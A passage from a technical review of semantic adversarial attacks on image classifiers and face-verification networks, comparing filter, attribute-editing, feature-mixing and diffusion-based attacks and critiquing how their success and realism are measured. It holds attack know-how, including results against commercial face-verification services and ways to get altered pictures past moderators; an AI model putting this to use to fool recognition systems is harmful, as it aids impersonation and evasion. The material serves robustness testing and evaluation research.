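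As printed, a similar formula for the smooth version compresses lightness from 0–100 to about 42–67, which would leave the picture flat and dull. Anyone who reimplements the attack should check the code for a rescaling step that the printed formula may omit.

The successor, FilterFool, can imitate other filters, including brightness adjustments. Its network learns the chosen filter's pixel changes, plus small deviations that make the classifier err. When Shamsabadi and colleagues showed 33 people FilterFool's images beside the plain filter's, they answered "no difference" 83.4% of the time. This shows that FilterFool imitates the filter well, but not that the filtered images look natural.

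They also measured how often plain filters change ResNet-50's label with no search at all. The rate was 6% for a logarithmic brightness filter and 29% for the detail filter that EdgeFool uses. The second figure puts the transfer results on the same 3,000 ImageNet photographs in a different light:

| Images shown to ResNet-50 | Label changed |
|---|---|
| Plain detail filter | 29% |
| EdgeFool, made against AlexNet | 27.2% |
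| EdgeFool, made against ResNet-18 | 27.8% |
| FilterFool, made against AlexNet | 32.4% |
| FilterFool, made against ResNet-18 | 33.1% |
| EdgeFool, made against ResNet-50 | 98.1% |
| FilterFool, made against ResNet-50 | 100% |

The search adds at most about four points over a sharpening filter alone when the attacker can't access the model. Claims that filter attacks transfer should be compared with this baseline.

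Many of EdgeFool's errors are also minor. It caused ResNet-50 to name another breed of dog for 351 of 390 dog photographs. The right label was among the model's top five guesses for 84.0% of all the photographs, compared with 90.6% before the attack. FilterFool sorts ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. It lowers the scores of every label in the original label's group and raises the highest score outside that group. With the detail filter, FilterFool always moved ResNet-50's prediction into another group, while EdgeFool did so for 37.4% of photographs. FilterFool left the right label among the top five for 2.6%.

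### Comparing the constraints

| Attack | Source of the texture | Where it may change the picture | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| tAdv | Nearest image of the target class | Everywhere | 14 steps, or up to three rounds of 14 |
| AdvCam | A reference picture the attacker chooses | Inside a mask | Style, content and smoothness losses |
| EdgeFool | The photograph itself | Everywhere, lightness only | Threshold on the difference from a smoothing filter |
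| FilterFool | The photograph itself, with a chosen filter | Everywhere | Threshold on the difference from that filter |

A limit on optimisation steps is easy to set, but it doesn't show how much the images changed. In the tAdv results, a single round of 14 optimisation steps produced average maximum changes of 50 or 60 channel steps, depending on the texture weight. The filter thresholds are more informative because they refer to a known operation, but the filter itself may change the image a lot.

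AdvCam's mask guarantees that the image stays the same outside the chosen region, but not that the object stays recognisable inside it. Inside the region, AdvCam relies on a content loss that uses a neural network's features to measure whether the object has stayed the same. Such features can differ from what people see, which is why adversarial examples exist. The 2022 style attack has a similar weakness because it stops when its content loss passes a limit. For a tester, the safest of these constraints is a mask that leaves the object untouched, as with the price tag and the wall posters, provided that nothing added to the background would lead a person to choose another label.

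## Editing attributes with conditional generators

Neither a colour rule nor a set of texture statistics can make a face look older or put glasses on it. For such edits an attacker needs a conditional generator that has learned from many photographs what the attribute looks like. The generator $G$ takes a photograph $x$ and a list of numbers $a$, one for each attribute, and returns the edited photograph $G(x,a)$. One number might control glasses, with 0 for none and 1 for a pair. The attacker searches over these few numbers and leaves the pixels to the generator:

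$$\min_a\; L\big(F(G(x,a)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_{\min}\le a_i\le a_{\max}\ \text{for every attribute } i.$$

The loss $L$ falls as the prediction of the classifier $F$ moves away from the correct label $y$. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the attributes $a$ by backpropagating through the classifier and then the generator.

This problem sets no limit on the pixel change, so only the generator keeps the rest of the photograph the same. If it does that badly, a tester can't tell whether the attribute caused the classifier's error.

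### Searching the attribute inputs

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts faces into male and female, using two existing face editors, Fader Networks and AttGAN. Both editors compress a photograph into a code, then rebuild it from that code and numbers that specify its attributes. A Fader Network learns to keep attribute information out of the code by training against a second network that predicts the attributes from it. The decoder, which rebuilds the photograph, must then get the attributes from the numbers, so changing a number changes the face. AttGAN allows attribute information in the code, and instead uses a classifier to check that the output has the requested attribute and a reconstruction loss to penalize other changes.

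The attack minimizes the same Carlini and Wagner penalty as ReColorAdv, applied to the edited picture $G(x,a)$. The penalty is the right label's score minus the highest other score, or zero if that difference is negative. If the right label scores 4 and the highest-scoring other label scores 1, the penalty is 3. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal. The formula printed in the paper reverses the two scores, which would make the penalty zero for every correctly classified photograph and leave nothing to minimize.

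Each attribute may range from −3 to 3 in a Fader Network and from −1 to 1 in AttGAN. A Fader Network receives an attribute as the pair $(1-a,\,a)$, so a value of 3 enters as (−2, 3). This is far outside the values used in training, where the labels record only whether an attribute is present. Joshi and colleagues chose the limits to keep the generator's output valid. The limits don't correspond to a fixed amount of visible change, so the same value could alter one face slightly and another a great deal.

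The test used 500 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The classifier's original accuracy was 99.7%, though the paper's appendix lists it as 95.6%. The last column gives its accuracy when the attacker tries only ten random settings per photograph and keeps the worst.

| Attributes the attacker may edit | Generator | Accuracy under attack | Ten random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
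| Eyeglasses | Fader | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | Fader | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | Fader | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | Fader | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | Fader | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | Three Faders in a row | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | AttGAN | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| The same five and eyebrows | AttGAN | 39.4% | 40.4% |

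Editing three attributes with a single Fader Network lowers accuracy much more than editing one. The same was true of a classifier that judged age, where editing one attribute left accuracy at 48% to 70% and editing three left it at 7% to 28%.

The results from random values of a single attribute are oddly low. Searching for a nose shape fooled the classifier on about 86% of faces, but trying ten random values fooled it on only about 10%. If both methods covered the range from −3 to 3 evenly, the values that cause an error would have to fill only about 1% of that range on a typical face. It seems more likely that the random values came from a narrower range. A tester checking one attribute can avoid this uncertainty by trying 61 evenly spaced values, from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and plotting the results.

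With AttGAN, the search left accuracy at 70.4%, while ten random settings of the same five attributes lowered it to 32.8%. The 70.4% therefore reflects a failed search and is little evidence about the classifier. Joshi and colleagues blame the eyebrows for a drop of about 30 points, but with random settings, accuracy rose when they added the eyebrows. A moustache may also change the answer a person would give, in which case the classifier's new label isn't a mistake. The paper reports no human labels for the edited faces.

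Joshi and colleagues back up the effect of extra attributes with a proof for a much simpler case, a linear classifier that separates two round clouds of points. The attacker may add any combination of $k$ fixed directions to a point, as long as no coordinate moves by more than $\epsilon$. Write $m$ for the classifier's margin, $\sigma$ for the spread of each cloud and $c$ for a constant that depends on the directions. The share of points that the attacker can push to the wrong side is then at most

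$$\exp\left(-\frac{(m-kc\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad\text{provided that } m\ge kc\epsilon.$$

With $m=4$, $\sigma=1$ and $c\epsilon=0.5$, the limit is 0.2% for one direction and 13.5% for four. Because this is an upper limit, extra directions weaken the guarantee but do not necessarily increase errors. A face generator is also far from linear, and proofs for generator edits need other methods, which a later section covers.

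The paper's comparison with pixel attacks is less useful. To make it fair, the researchers let those attacks change each channel by as much as their own edits had, which was 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 222 steps of 255. Changes that large can turn a photograph into almost any other picture. The Carlini and Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0%, but PGD, which takes repeated small steps within the cap, only reduced it to 26.2%, so PGD was probably badly set up. The attribute attack reduced accuracy to 1%, but this doesn't show that attribute edits are the stronger kind of attack.

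### Mixing the feature maps of two pictures

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked face verification, in which a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. The network turns each photograph into a list of features and accepts the pair if the distance between the lists is below a threshold. The attacker edits a photograph of one person until it matches a chosen other person, $x^{tgt}$, by minimizing

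$$L_{adv}=\max\big(\kappa,\;d(x^*,x^{tgt})\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\kappa$ the threshold. Once the pair is close enough to pass, a smaller distance brings no further reward.

Their generator, StarGAN, also takes a list of attributes. Let $c$ describe the original face, say with black hair, and $c^{new}$ the same face with blonde hair. The obvious attack, which mixes the two lists as $\alpha c+(1-\alpha)c^{new}$ and searches for the best $\alpha$, almost never worked. On four verification networks, it succeeded for between one and four of 1,280 people (0.08% to 0.31%).

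SemanticAdv instead mixes the pictures halfway through the generator. The first half, $G_{enc}$, turns the photograph and attributes into feature maps, and the second half, $G_{dec}$, turns feature maps into a picture:

$$x^*=G_{dec}(f^*),\qquad f^*=\beta\odot G_{enc}(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot G_{enc}(x,c^{new}).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that every value in the maps has its own mixing weight in $\beta$, between 0 and 1. If a value is 2 for the black-haired face and 6 for the blonde one, a weight of 0.25 gives 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5. If the value is 3 in both, the result is 3 whatever the weight. The search can therefore change only what the edit has already changed, which keeps the rest of the image the same.

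A second term keeps the weights similar at neighbouring positions:

$$L_{smooth}=\sum_{h,w}\|\beta_{h+1,w}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2+\sum_{h,w}\|\beta_{h,w+1}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2.$$

Two neighbouring weights of 0.25 and 0.75 add 0.25 to this sum. The term compares positions only within the same feature map, so different maps can have completely different weights without increasing it.

The method has many weights, with 262,144 in the street-scene version (maps of 1,024 channels with 16 × 16 positions each) for a picture with 196,608 channel values. The edit roughly limits where and in what direction the picture can change, but within those limits the attacker has about as much freedom as in a pixel attack.

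That freedom explains the success rates. Qiu and colleagues made 17 versions of each face, each with a different attribute, such as hair colour, pale skin or a smile. These are the results on the four networks:

| | Threshold that wrongly accepts 1 pair in 1,000 | 1 pair in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 17 edits succeeds | 100% | 100% |
| Average over the 17 edits | 99.0–100% | 76.6–95.6% |
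| All 17 edits succeed | 92.0–99.8% | 19.8–67.0% |

The 100% in the top row is the success rate when the attacker gets 17 attempts per face. The average is the better figure for claims about a single attribute. At the looser threshold, nearly every attribute works, so the choice of attribute seems to matter little. Similarly, tAdv succeeded with any texture.

At the stricter threshold, edits to the mouth or eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while edits that added pale skin or eyeglasses succeeded more often. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the networks are more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour. But pale skin alters the whole face and an open mouth only a small part of it, so the skin edit gives the search many more useful weights. Comparing a colour edit and a shape edit that cover equal areas would show whether colour or area explains the difference.

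The images fool other networks more often when they pass the threshold by a wider margin. Images that only just passed the looser threshold on one network succeeded on the others 1.8–23.6% of the time. Qiu and colleagues then made images for the stricter threshold and tested them at the looser one, where they succeeded 61.7–88.8% of the time. When they also tested at the stricter threshold, the rate was at most 0.5%.

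They also submitted images to commercial services in 2019, without querying the services during the search. At the thresholds for one false match in 1,000, Face++ accepted 67.7% of the altered faces as the chosen person, and AliYun accepted 36.5%. The best pixel attack reached 56.1% on Face++ and 30.0% on AliYun. Face++ accepted 2.0% of the original photographs and 4.2% of the ordinary edits, so a small part of the 67.7% isn't due to the attack.

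For street scenes, the generator's input is a map that marks which pixels are road, car or person, and the edit adds an object to the map. Qiu and colleagues used such edits to attack a segmentation network. In one picture, they inserted a car near a pedestrian, and the network no longer detected the pedestrian. In another, an inserted car made the network label a cyclist as a pedestrian. They give no success rate for these scenes, so the examples show only that the method can work outside faces. The driving photographs in which Joshi and colleagues changed the time of day, and a classifier mistook cars for trucks or traffic signs, likewise show only this.

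### Diffusion models and written instructions

StarGAN and AttGAN can edit only a fixed list of attributes, and only in the kind of image they were trained on. A diffusion model is more flexible, but an attacker who uses one to search for adversarial images doesn't necessarily control which property changes.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, add noise to a photograph until they have a noisy code $x_T$ of the same size. They then adjust this code, the diffusion model's weights $\theta$, or both, so that removing the noise produces a picture that the classifier gets wrong:

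$$\min_{\theta,\,x_T}\;\lambda\,D_{LPIPS}(x_0,\hat x_0)-D_{KL}\big(F(x_0),F(\hat x_0)\big).$$

$D_{LPIPS}$, the automatic measure used to evaluate ALA, measures the visual difference between the photograph $x_0$ and the new picture $\hat x_0$. It is the only term in the loss that keeps the new picture close to the original. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the classifier's output has changed. No term refers to a specific attribute, so although the paper calls the attack semantic, a tester can't tell from a successful attack which property caused the error.

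A faster version skips the gradient search. It takes a photograph of another person, finds the parts that matter most to the classifier, and copies those parts of that photograph's noisy code into the original's. If the label doesn't change, it adjusts the mask that selects the parts and tries again.

The target was a ResNet-18 that recognizes 307 people with 89.05% accuracy. Each attack used 500 photographs and succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong name. The FID between two sets of real photographs was 30.67.

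| Attack | What it searches | Success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, with the target's gradients | Noisy code | 100% | 37.93 |
| | Model weights | 99.2% | 36.61 |
| Diffusion, with a substitute's gradients | Noisy code | 59.18% | 114.99 |
| | Model weights | 100% | 96.88 |
| Copying parts of another face (Grad-CAM masks) | Size of the mask | 98.8–99.2% | 64.4–65.8 |
| Joshi and colleagues' attack, with AttGAN | Age | 71.8% | 48.92 |
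| LatentHSJA | A GAN's code, from labels only | 100% | 83.52 |

Age is the only nameable property in the table, and editing it has the lowest success rate among the attacks that use the target's gradients, as one would expect of a search over a single number. The attack that reaches 100% with a substitute still queries the target, because Wang and colleagues check the target's label as they go and continue until it changes. The high FID suggests that the attack has often distorted the face by that point.

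LatentHSJA, which Na et al. published in 2022, suits an attacker who sees only the final label. It starts with a picture of someone else, which already has a wrong label, and moves it towards the original by changing its latent code in a GAN, an image generator trained against a network that detects generated images. How close it gets depends only on the number of queries. Wang and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries instead of the default 20,000 and found that the results still didn't look much like the original person. Success is almost guaranteed with this kind of attack, so the remaining distance from the original is a more useful measure than the success rate.

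Written instructions bring back a named property. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Attack*, start from InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a photograph according to a sentence such as "make it snowy". At every step the model makes three estimates of the noise: one with no guidance, one that takes the photograph into account, and one that also takes the sentence into account. Call them $e_0$, $e_I$ and $e_{IL}$. The attack combines them as

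$$\tilde e=e_0+s_I\,\alpha\odot(e_I-e_0)+s_T\,\beta\odot(e_{IL}-e_I).$$

The fixed numbers $s_I$ and $s_T$ set how strongly the photograph and the instruction normally steer the result. The attacker searches over $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which hold a value between 0 and 1 for every entry of the model's compressed image. If the three estimates for one entry are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with $s_I=2$ and $s_T=5$, the ordinary edit gives 0.2 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.8. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.1 for that entry cuts the instruction's contribution from 2.0 to 0.2 and the total to 1.0.

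Reducing $\alpha$ weakens the original photograph's influence, so the scene is less likely to stay the same. Liu and colleagues therefore limited the perceptual difference between the original and the result. They also had GPT-4 write instructions to suit each photograph, covering weather, lighting, background, style, and the colour and shape of objects. Changing an object's shape is the most likely of these edits to change the correct label.

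The attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained Swin-L, then the strongest model on the RobustBench ImageNet leaderboard, to 4.98%. The model's leaderboard accuracy under small pixel changes was 59.56%. However, like SemanticAdv, the attack has a separate weight for every position, so much of its strength may come from the fine pattern of the weights rather than from the snow.

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) generates an image from a written instruction instead of editing a photograph, so there is no original content to preserve. Because one instruction fits many different images, the direction that helps the attack keeps changing as the image takes shape. The method, InSUR, steadies the search by roughly predicting the finished image at each step. A mask on the guidance controls how closely the image has to follow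 the instruction, which also supplies the intended label. InSUR uses the hierarchy of labels to decide what counts as an error, because an instruction that asks for a dog doesn't specify a breed.

### Separating the edit from everything else that changed

A classifier may fail on a face with new glasses because the generator changed who the person appears to be, rather than because of the glasses. The clearest case is the method of Wang and colleagues, which copies the parts of another face that matter most for recognition, such as the eyes and nose. If enough parts come from the other person, a human might also identify the face as that person, and the classifier would be right.

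SemanticAdv is open to the same objection, that its edits may change whose face is shown. Qiu and colleagues chose attributes that should preserve identity, such as expression and hair colour. They also asked 77 people whether the altered face or the original looked more reasonable, and participants chose the altered face in 39.1% of trials, but this question didn't test whether identity was preserved. To rule out identity drift, a tester would have to show people the altered face with another photograph of the original person and one of the target person, and ask whom the altered face shows.

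Editing one attribute can also change others. If older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often, a generator that makes a face older may add glasses. Joshi and colleagues call this coupling a key obstacle to their approach and found that it made networks that edit several attributes hard to train. It could also distort their results. Glasses alone reduced the gender classifier's accuracy to 52%, so if an age edit sometimes adds glasses, errors caused by the glasses would be attributed to age. Running a separate attribute classifier on each picture before and after the edit would reveal most such cases. The problem is worse for anyone who uses edits across a dataset to diagnose a model, because the only finding is which attribute affects the model's predictions.

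A generator may fool the classifier even without changing an attribute, because no generator rebuilds a photograph perfectly. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *SCA* that attacks which convert a photograph into a diffusion model's code often distort its content substantially when they convert it back. Joshi and colleagues argue that reconstruction error did little harm in their tests, because the classifier was right about most random edits. Its accuracy on those edits was 81% to 96% for the single Fader Networks, but only 32.8% and 40.4% for AttGAN. The AttGAN failures could come from the attribute changes or from poor reconstruction, and the published figures don't show which.

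The control is to classify the reconstruction with its attributes unchanged, $G(x,c)$, and then the ordinary edit, $G(x,c^{new})$, before any search. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all of 100 photographs, 90 of the reconstructions, 85 of the ordinary edits and 20 of the attacked images. The attack's apparent success rate is 80%, but the generator accounts for 10 of the errors and the ordinary edit for 5 more. The simplest correction is to exclude every photograph whose reconstruction the classifier gets wrong, just as a careful tester excludes misclassified originals.

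Qiu and colleagues ran this control. They first reduced the error by searching for an input whose reconstruction matches the original photograph. At the looser threshold, the unedited reconstructions then passed as the chosen person at most 0.23% of the time, and the ordinary edits at most 0.31%, even with 17 attempts. Neither ever passed at the stricter thresholds. For each network, the ordinary edits and the search over $\alpha$ had identical rates, so adjusting how blonde the hair was did not raise the success rate. Almost all of SemanticAdv's success comes from the pattern of weights in $\beta$.

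The control is weaker than it looks, though, because a random error is unlikely to make a face resemble one particular stranger. The same error could easily stop the network from recognizing the original person, which Qiu and colleagues didn't test. If an attack counts any wrong label as a success, reconstruction alone will probably produce much higher success rates. The equivalent control for a diffusion attack is to add and remove the noise without any search. A method like InSUR has no photograph to rebuild, so the control is to generate pictures from the same instructions and starting noise with the attack switched off, and count how many the classifier gets wrong.

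## Checking whether the altered images look plausible

Many attacks limit colours or textures to ones their designers consider plausible, but people still need to check the results. Yuan and colleagues write that colour attacks succeed in "fooling both human eyes and deep neural networks", and Shamsabadi says that people perceive ColorFool's colour ranges as natural. Researchers have tested one attack, cAdv, in two large human studies. In the first, participants could barely pick out its images, but in the second they rated most of them as modified.

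### Choosing the more realistic of two pictures

The first study, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, covers cAdv and the texture attack tAdv. The researchers used 200 altered images and their 200 originals for each version of an attack. Paid workers, 598 in all, saw an altered and an unaltered image together for three seconds and picked the one that looked realistic. An attack's score is the share of trials in which they picked the altered image, so 0.5 means they couldn't tell the difference. The best version of cAdv scored 0.476 and the best version of tAdv scored 0.433.

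If workers spot the altered picture in a share $q$ of the pairs and guess in the rest, the score is $(1-q)/2$. This gives a $q$ of about 5% for cAdv and 13% for tAdv. An ordinary pixel attack, allowed to change pixel values by up to about 88 out of 255, scored 0.332, which gives a $q$ of 34%, although cAdv's largest changes were bigger.

Each score is based on at least 6,000 judgements. If these were independent, guessing would give a score within 0.013 of 0.5 about 19 times in 20. Workers therefore probably did a little better than chance against both attacks.

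Another problem is that many pairs probably showed two different photographs. Matching 200 altered images with their own originals gives only 200 pairs, but the study used 600 for each attack. The scores for individual classes also suggest mismatched pairs. With cAdv, workers picked the altered picture 65% of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and 30% of the time when it showed a photocopier. An ordinary pixel attack with far smaller changes gave 75% and 27%. Workers seem to have chosen partly by subject, which pushes every attack's average towards 0.5.

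### Rating one picture at a time

Fazlija and colleagues released the second study, *SCOOTER*, in 2025 and revised it in 2026. It had 346 participants, divided among six attacks. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They first had to pass a colour-blindness test, read a description of common signs of editing, and find the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed two of six attention checks. Careless raters would narrow the gap between the average ratings for real and altered images, which would make the altered images seem more realistic than they are.

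Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether two sets of pictures look alike. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it may miss a difference for lack of data. The equivalence test initially assumes that the average ratings of the two sets differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2 points. An attack passes only if the ratings rule out a difference larger than that in either direction.

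They chose the margin by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants for each of the three colour attacks. The average rating of real photographs varied by up to about 0.2 points either way. The margin therefore reflects how much the result depends on who takes part, not the smallest difference that would matter to an attacker.

The attacked model was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained within L-infinity 4/255, and any wrong label counted as a success.

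| Attack | Success rate | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.063 | +0.921 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | +0.919 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.687 | +1.029 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | +1.000 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | +0.587 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | +0.715 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test, and even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. The last three attacks use diffusion models. DiffAttack mostly alters edges in the background, AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds, and ACA produces effectively a new picture. A seventh attack, designed to transfer between models, succeeded on only 3.6% of the photographs and also failed the test.

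The gap between real and altered images is a better guide than the average for altered images alone, because participants who saw AdvPP's or ACA's images trusted the real photographs less than participants in the other experiments did. They also spent more than eight seconds on each picture, compared with about six in the other experiments. ACA's images have a slightly lower average than those of the hue and saturation shift, but a smaller gap.

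Participants saw only the images that fooled the model, so the attacks were rated on different sets of photographs. Natural Color Fool succeeded on about 2,735 of the 2,966 originals. AdvPP succeeded on only about 241, and those were presumably among the easiest to attack. AdvPP's images might look much worse if it had to match Natural Color Fool's 92% success rate. It would be fairer to compare ratings only for photographs on which every attack succeeded.

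### Why the studies disagree about cAdv

The version of cAdv in *SCOOTER* has the same main settings as one that scored 0.473 in the first study, so the settings don't explain the disagreement.

The attacked model may explain part of the difference. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, and a hardened model may need larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues found the distortions less pronounced in the original papers' example pictures and suggest that the model may be the reason, though the papers may also have shown their best pictures. The difference in the attackers' goals would have the opposite effect, because Bhattad and colleagues had the harder goal of producing a chosen label. Running cAdv against an ordinary ResNet-50 and showing the results to people under the *SCOOTER* procedure would separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure.

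The question and the viewing conditions also differed. Workers in the first study saw each pair for only three seconds, then had up to five minutes to choose the more realistic picture. Participants in *SCOOTER* had just learned to look for unnatural colours and had no time limit. Seeing two pictures side by side usually makes a change easier to spot, but not if the pictures show different subjects. The first study is closer to how people see a picture in passing, while *SCOOTER* is closer to how a moderator checks for manipulated pictures.

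People sometimes rate altered images as nearly real. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes an attack that imitates natural damage to traffic signs. When 32 people rated realism from 1 to 5, real signs averaged 4.17 and signs with the imitation damage scored almost as high. Real signs wear out, so viewers have little reason to suspect the damage. But each group of pictures also contained signs altered with laser light and with shadows, which may have made the worn signs look more realistic by comparison.

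### Whether people still recognize the object

*SCOOTER* measured whether pictures looked modified, and participants never had to name the object. They were told to mark greyscale photographs as modified, even though a dog is still recognizable in greyscale. Therefore, neither Natural Color Fool's average of −1.687 nor its 92.2% success rate shows whether its images kept their original labels. The question matters most for ACA, whose images only vaguely resemble the originals.

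*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of altering exercises to prevent cheating with AI, asked annotators whether the content needed to answer an exercise was the same in its clean and altered versions. Annotators saw the two versions in random order, without knowing which was which, and could answer "same", "unsure" or "different". Excluding the "unsure" answers, 97.8% were "same", even though the images had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of only 0.58. A tester should report the "unsure" answers too, because leaving them out can hide images that have become ambiguous.

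Some researchers now use a model for this check. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search for written editing instructions that change the background, weather, material or colour. A multimodal language model compares each successful edit with the original to check whether the main object is still the same. The same model also writes the instructions, so a mistake about what counts as a harmless edit could affect both steps.

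If an instruction names another ImageNet category, they don't count that category as a wrong answer. For example, if the instruction puts a dog on a beach, a beach label isn't counted as wrong because the picture does contain a beach.

### Automatic measures against human ratings

Human studies cost money (about £215 per attack for *SCOOTER*), so many papers rely on automatic measures. Fazlija and colleagues ranked the six attacks on eight of these measures, gave each attack from five points for first place to none for last, and added up the points. The table lists the attacks from the smallest gap in human ratings to the largest. Fréchet distance, one of the eight, works like FID but uses features from a different network, and a lower value again means a closer match.

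| Attack | Successful images, approx. | Points out of 40 | Fréchet distance | Gap in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 241 | 17 | 1,865 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 11 | 793 | 1.87 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 421 | 21 | 1,329 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 21 | 696 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 914 | 19 | 548 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 2,735 | 31 | 147 | 2.72 |

Natural Color Fool ranked first on the automatic measures but last when people judged the images. Part of the reason may be the number of images, since Fréchet distance tends to come out too high for small sets. Here the two smallest sets have the highest distances and the largest set has the lowest. Natural Color Fool also altered nearly every photograph, so its set shows almost the same subjects as the originals. Recalculating the distance with 241 images from each attack, made from the same photographs where possible, would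 show how much of its lead remains.

Measures that score each image separately avoid this problem, but they did poorly too. The most consistent of the 15 that Fazlija and colleagues tested was TOPIQ, which compares an altered image with its original. Its rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.46 for the hue and saturation shift, 0.13 for Natural Color Fool and −0.06 for cAdv. Noise in the human ratings lowers some of these figures. For Natural Color Fool, participants gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 images, fewer than two per image. But noise can't fully explain the low correlations, because AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each and the correlation was still only 0.10.

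Automatic measures also disagree about Natural Color Fool. In tests by Song and colleagues, its images scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the originals, but they ranked below those of ColorFool, DiffAttack and ACA on all five measures that judge an image without its original. *NatADiff* likewise reports that its own attack beat Natural Color Fool on three such measures. The same attack can therefore look good or bad depending on which kind of measure a paper reports.

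*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses both kinds to argue that its attacks preserve the content and still look natural. A lower NIQE score means an image is closer to the statistics of natural images. The altered images scored between 4.90 and 5.74, and the unaltered ones scored 5.64. Some altered images scored better than the real photographs, so a good NIQE score is not evidence that an image looks unaltered.

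When a test compares only a few attacks, agreement between an automatic measure and human ratings is weak evidence that the measure is reliable. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) had 72 people rate the visible faults that three attacks left in pictures of faces. One automatic measure, CLIP-IQA, ranked the attacks in the same order as people did. Another, total variation, agreed on the best attack but reversed the other two. With only three attacks, a random order would match the human one a sixth of the time.

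Fazlija and colleagues also gave their rating instructions to GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real. It rated between 89% and 95% of the images from the colour attacks and DiffAttack as modified, but only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. Rating nearly 3,000 images cost about $5, so such a model is a cheap way to reject obvious failures before paying people to rate the rest. A rating of "real" is much less reliable, because GPT-4o missed most of the images from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot.

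### What to record for each altered image

A tester should keep both pictures and record:

- the correct label, the model's prediction for the original and, if a generator made the edit, its prediction for the unedited reconstruction;
- the attack's settings, its goal, the number of tries and the model's new label;
- the size of the change in a unit that suits the attack, such as the hue shift or the greatest colour difference in any small window;
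- the labels people give the altered picture without having seen the original, including every "unsure";
- people's ratings of how modified it looks, with the same people's ratings of real photographs;
- how long people looked, and whether the original was beside it.

The number of raters needed depends on whether the tester wants to judge the attack as a whole or each image. One or two ratings per image are enough to estimate an attack's average over thousands of images. For a single image, if ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average of two has a standard error of 0.7 points, and reducing that to 0.2 takes 25 ratings. A tester who can't collect that many ratings for every image should use a random sample of images rather than choose them by eye.

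With these records, the tester can calculate a success rate for each kind of attacker. Suppose an attack fools the model on 90 of 100 photographs, people still name the right object in 70 of those 90, and 15 of those 70 also pass as unaltered. The success rate is 90% if the attack only has to fool the model, 70% if the object must also stay recognizable, and 15% if the picture must also look unaltered. The 70% rate is relevant to the streamer of the pirated boxing match, and the 15% rate to someone trying to get a picture past a suspicious moderator.

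## Testing adversarially trained and large pretrained models

An Lp-robust model's resistance to recolouring depends largely on how much the attack is allowed to change the colours. Two early tests on CIFAR-10 set very different limits on the colour change and got nearly opposite results.

### Free hue shifts and bounded recolouring

In 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran ran their hue and saturation search on a network that Madry et al. had adversarially trained against pixel changes. They wanted to check that their attack didn't work by adding something like noise, which such a network should resist. With up to 1,000 tries per image, the network's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. The attack fooled it on about 90% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 94% for the ordinary VGG16.

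A year later, Laidlaw and Feizi tested two adversarially trained networks with ReColorAdv, a colour attack that limits how far each colour can move. The networks were a ResNet-32 trained against pixel changes within L-infinity 8/255 and a larger WideResNet trained with TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against resistance to pixel changes. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent. StAdv is a spatial attack that moves parts of the picture by small distances.

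| Attack | Undefended ResNet-32 | ResNet-32, trained at 8/255 | WideResNet, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| ReColorAdv in RGB | 5.9 | 74.9 | 81.3 |
| ReColorAdv in CIELUV | 3.0 | 50.6 | 59.2 |
| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 53.6 |
| ReColorAdv in CIELUV and pixel changes | 0.0 | 8.9 | 22.0 |
| Spatial and pixel changes | 0.0 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| All three | 0.0 | 2.2 | 5.7 |

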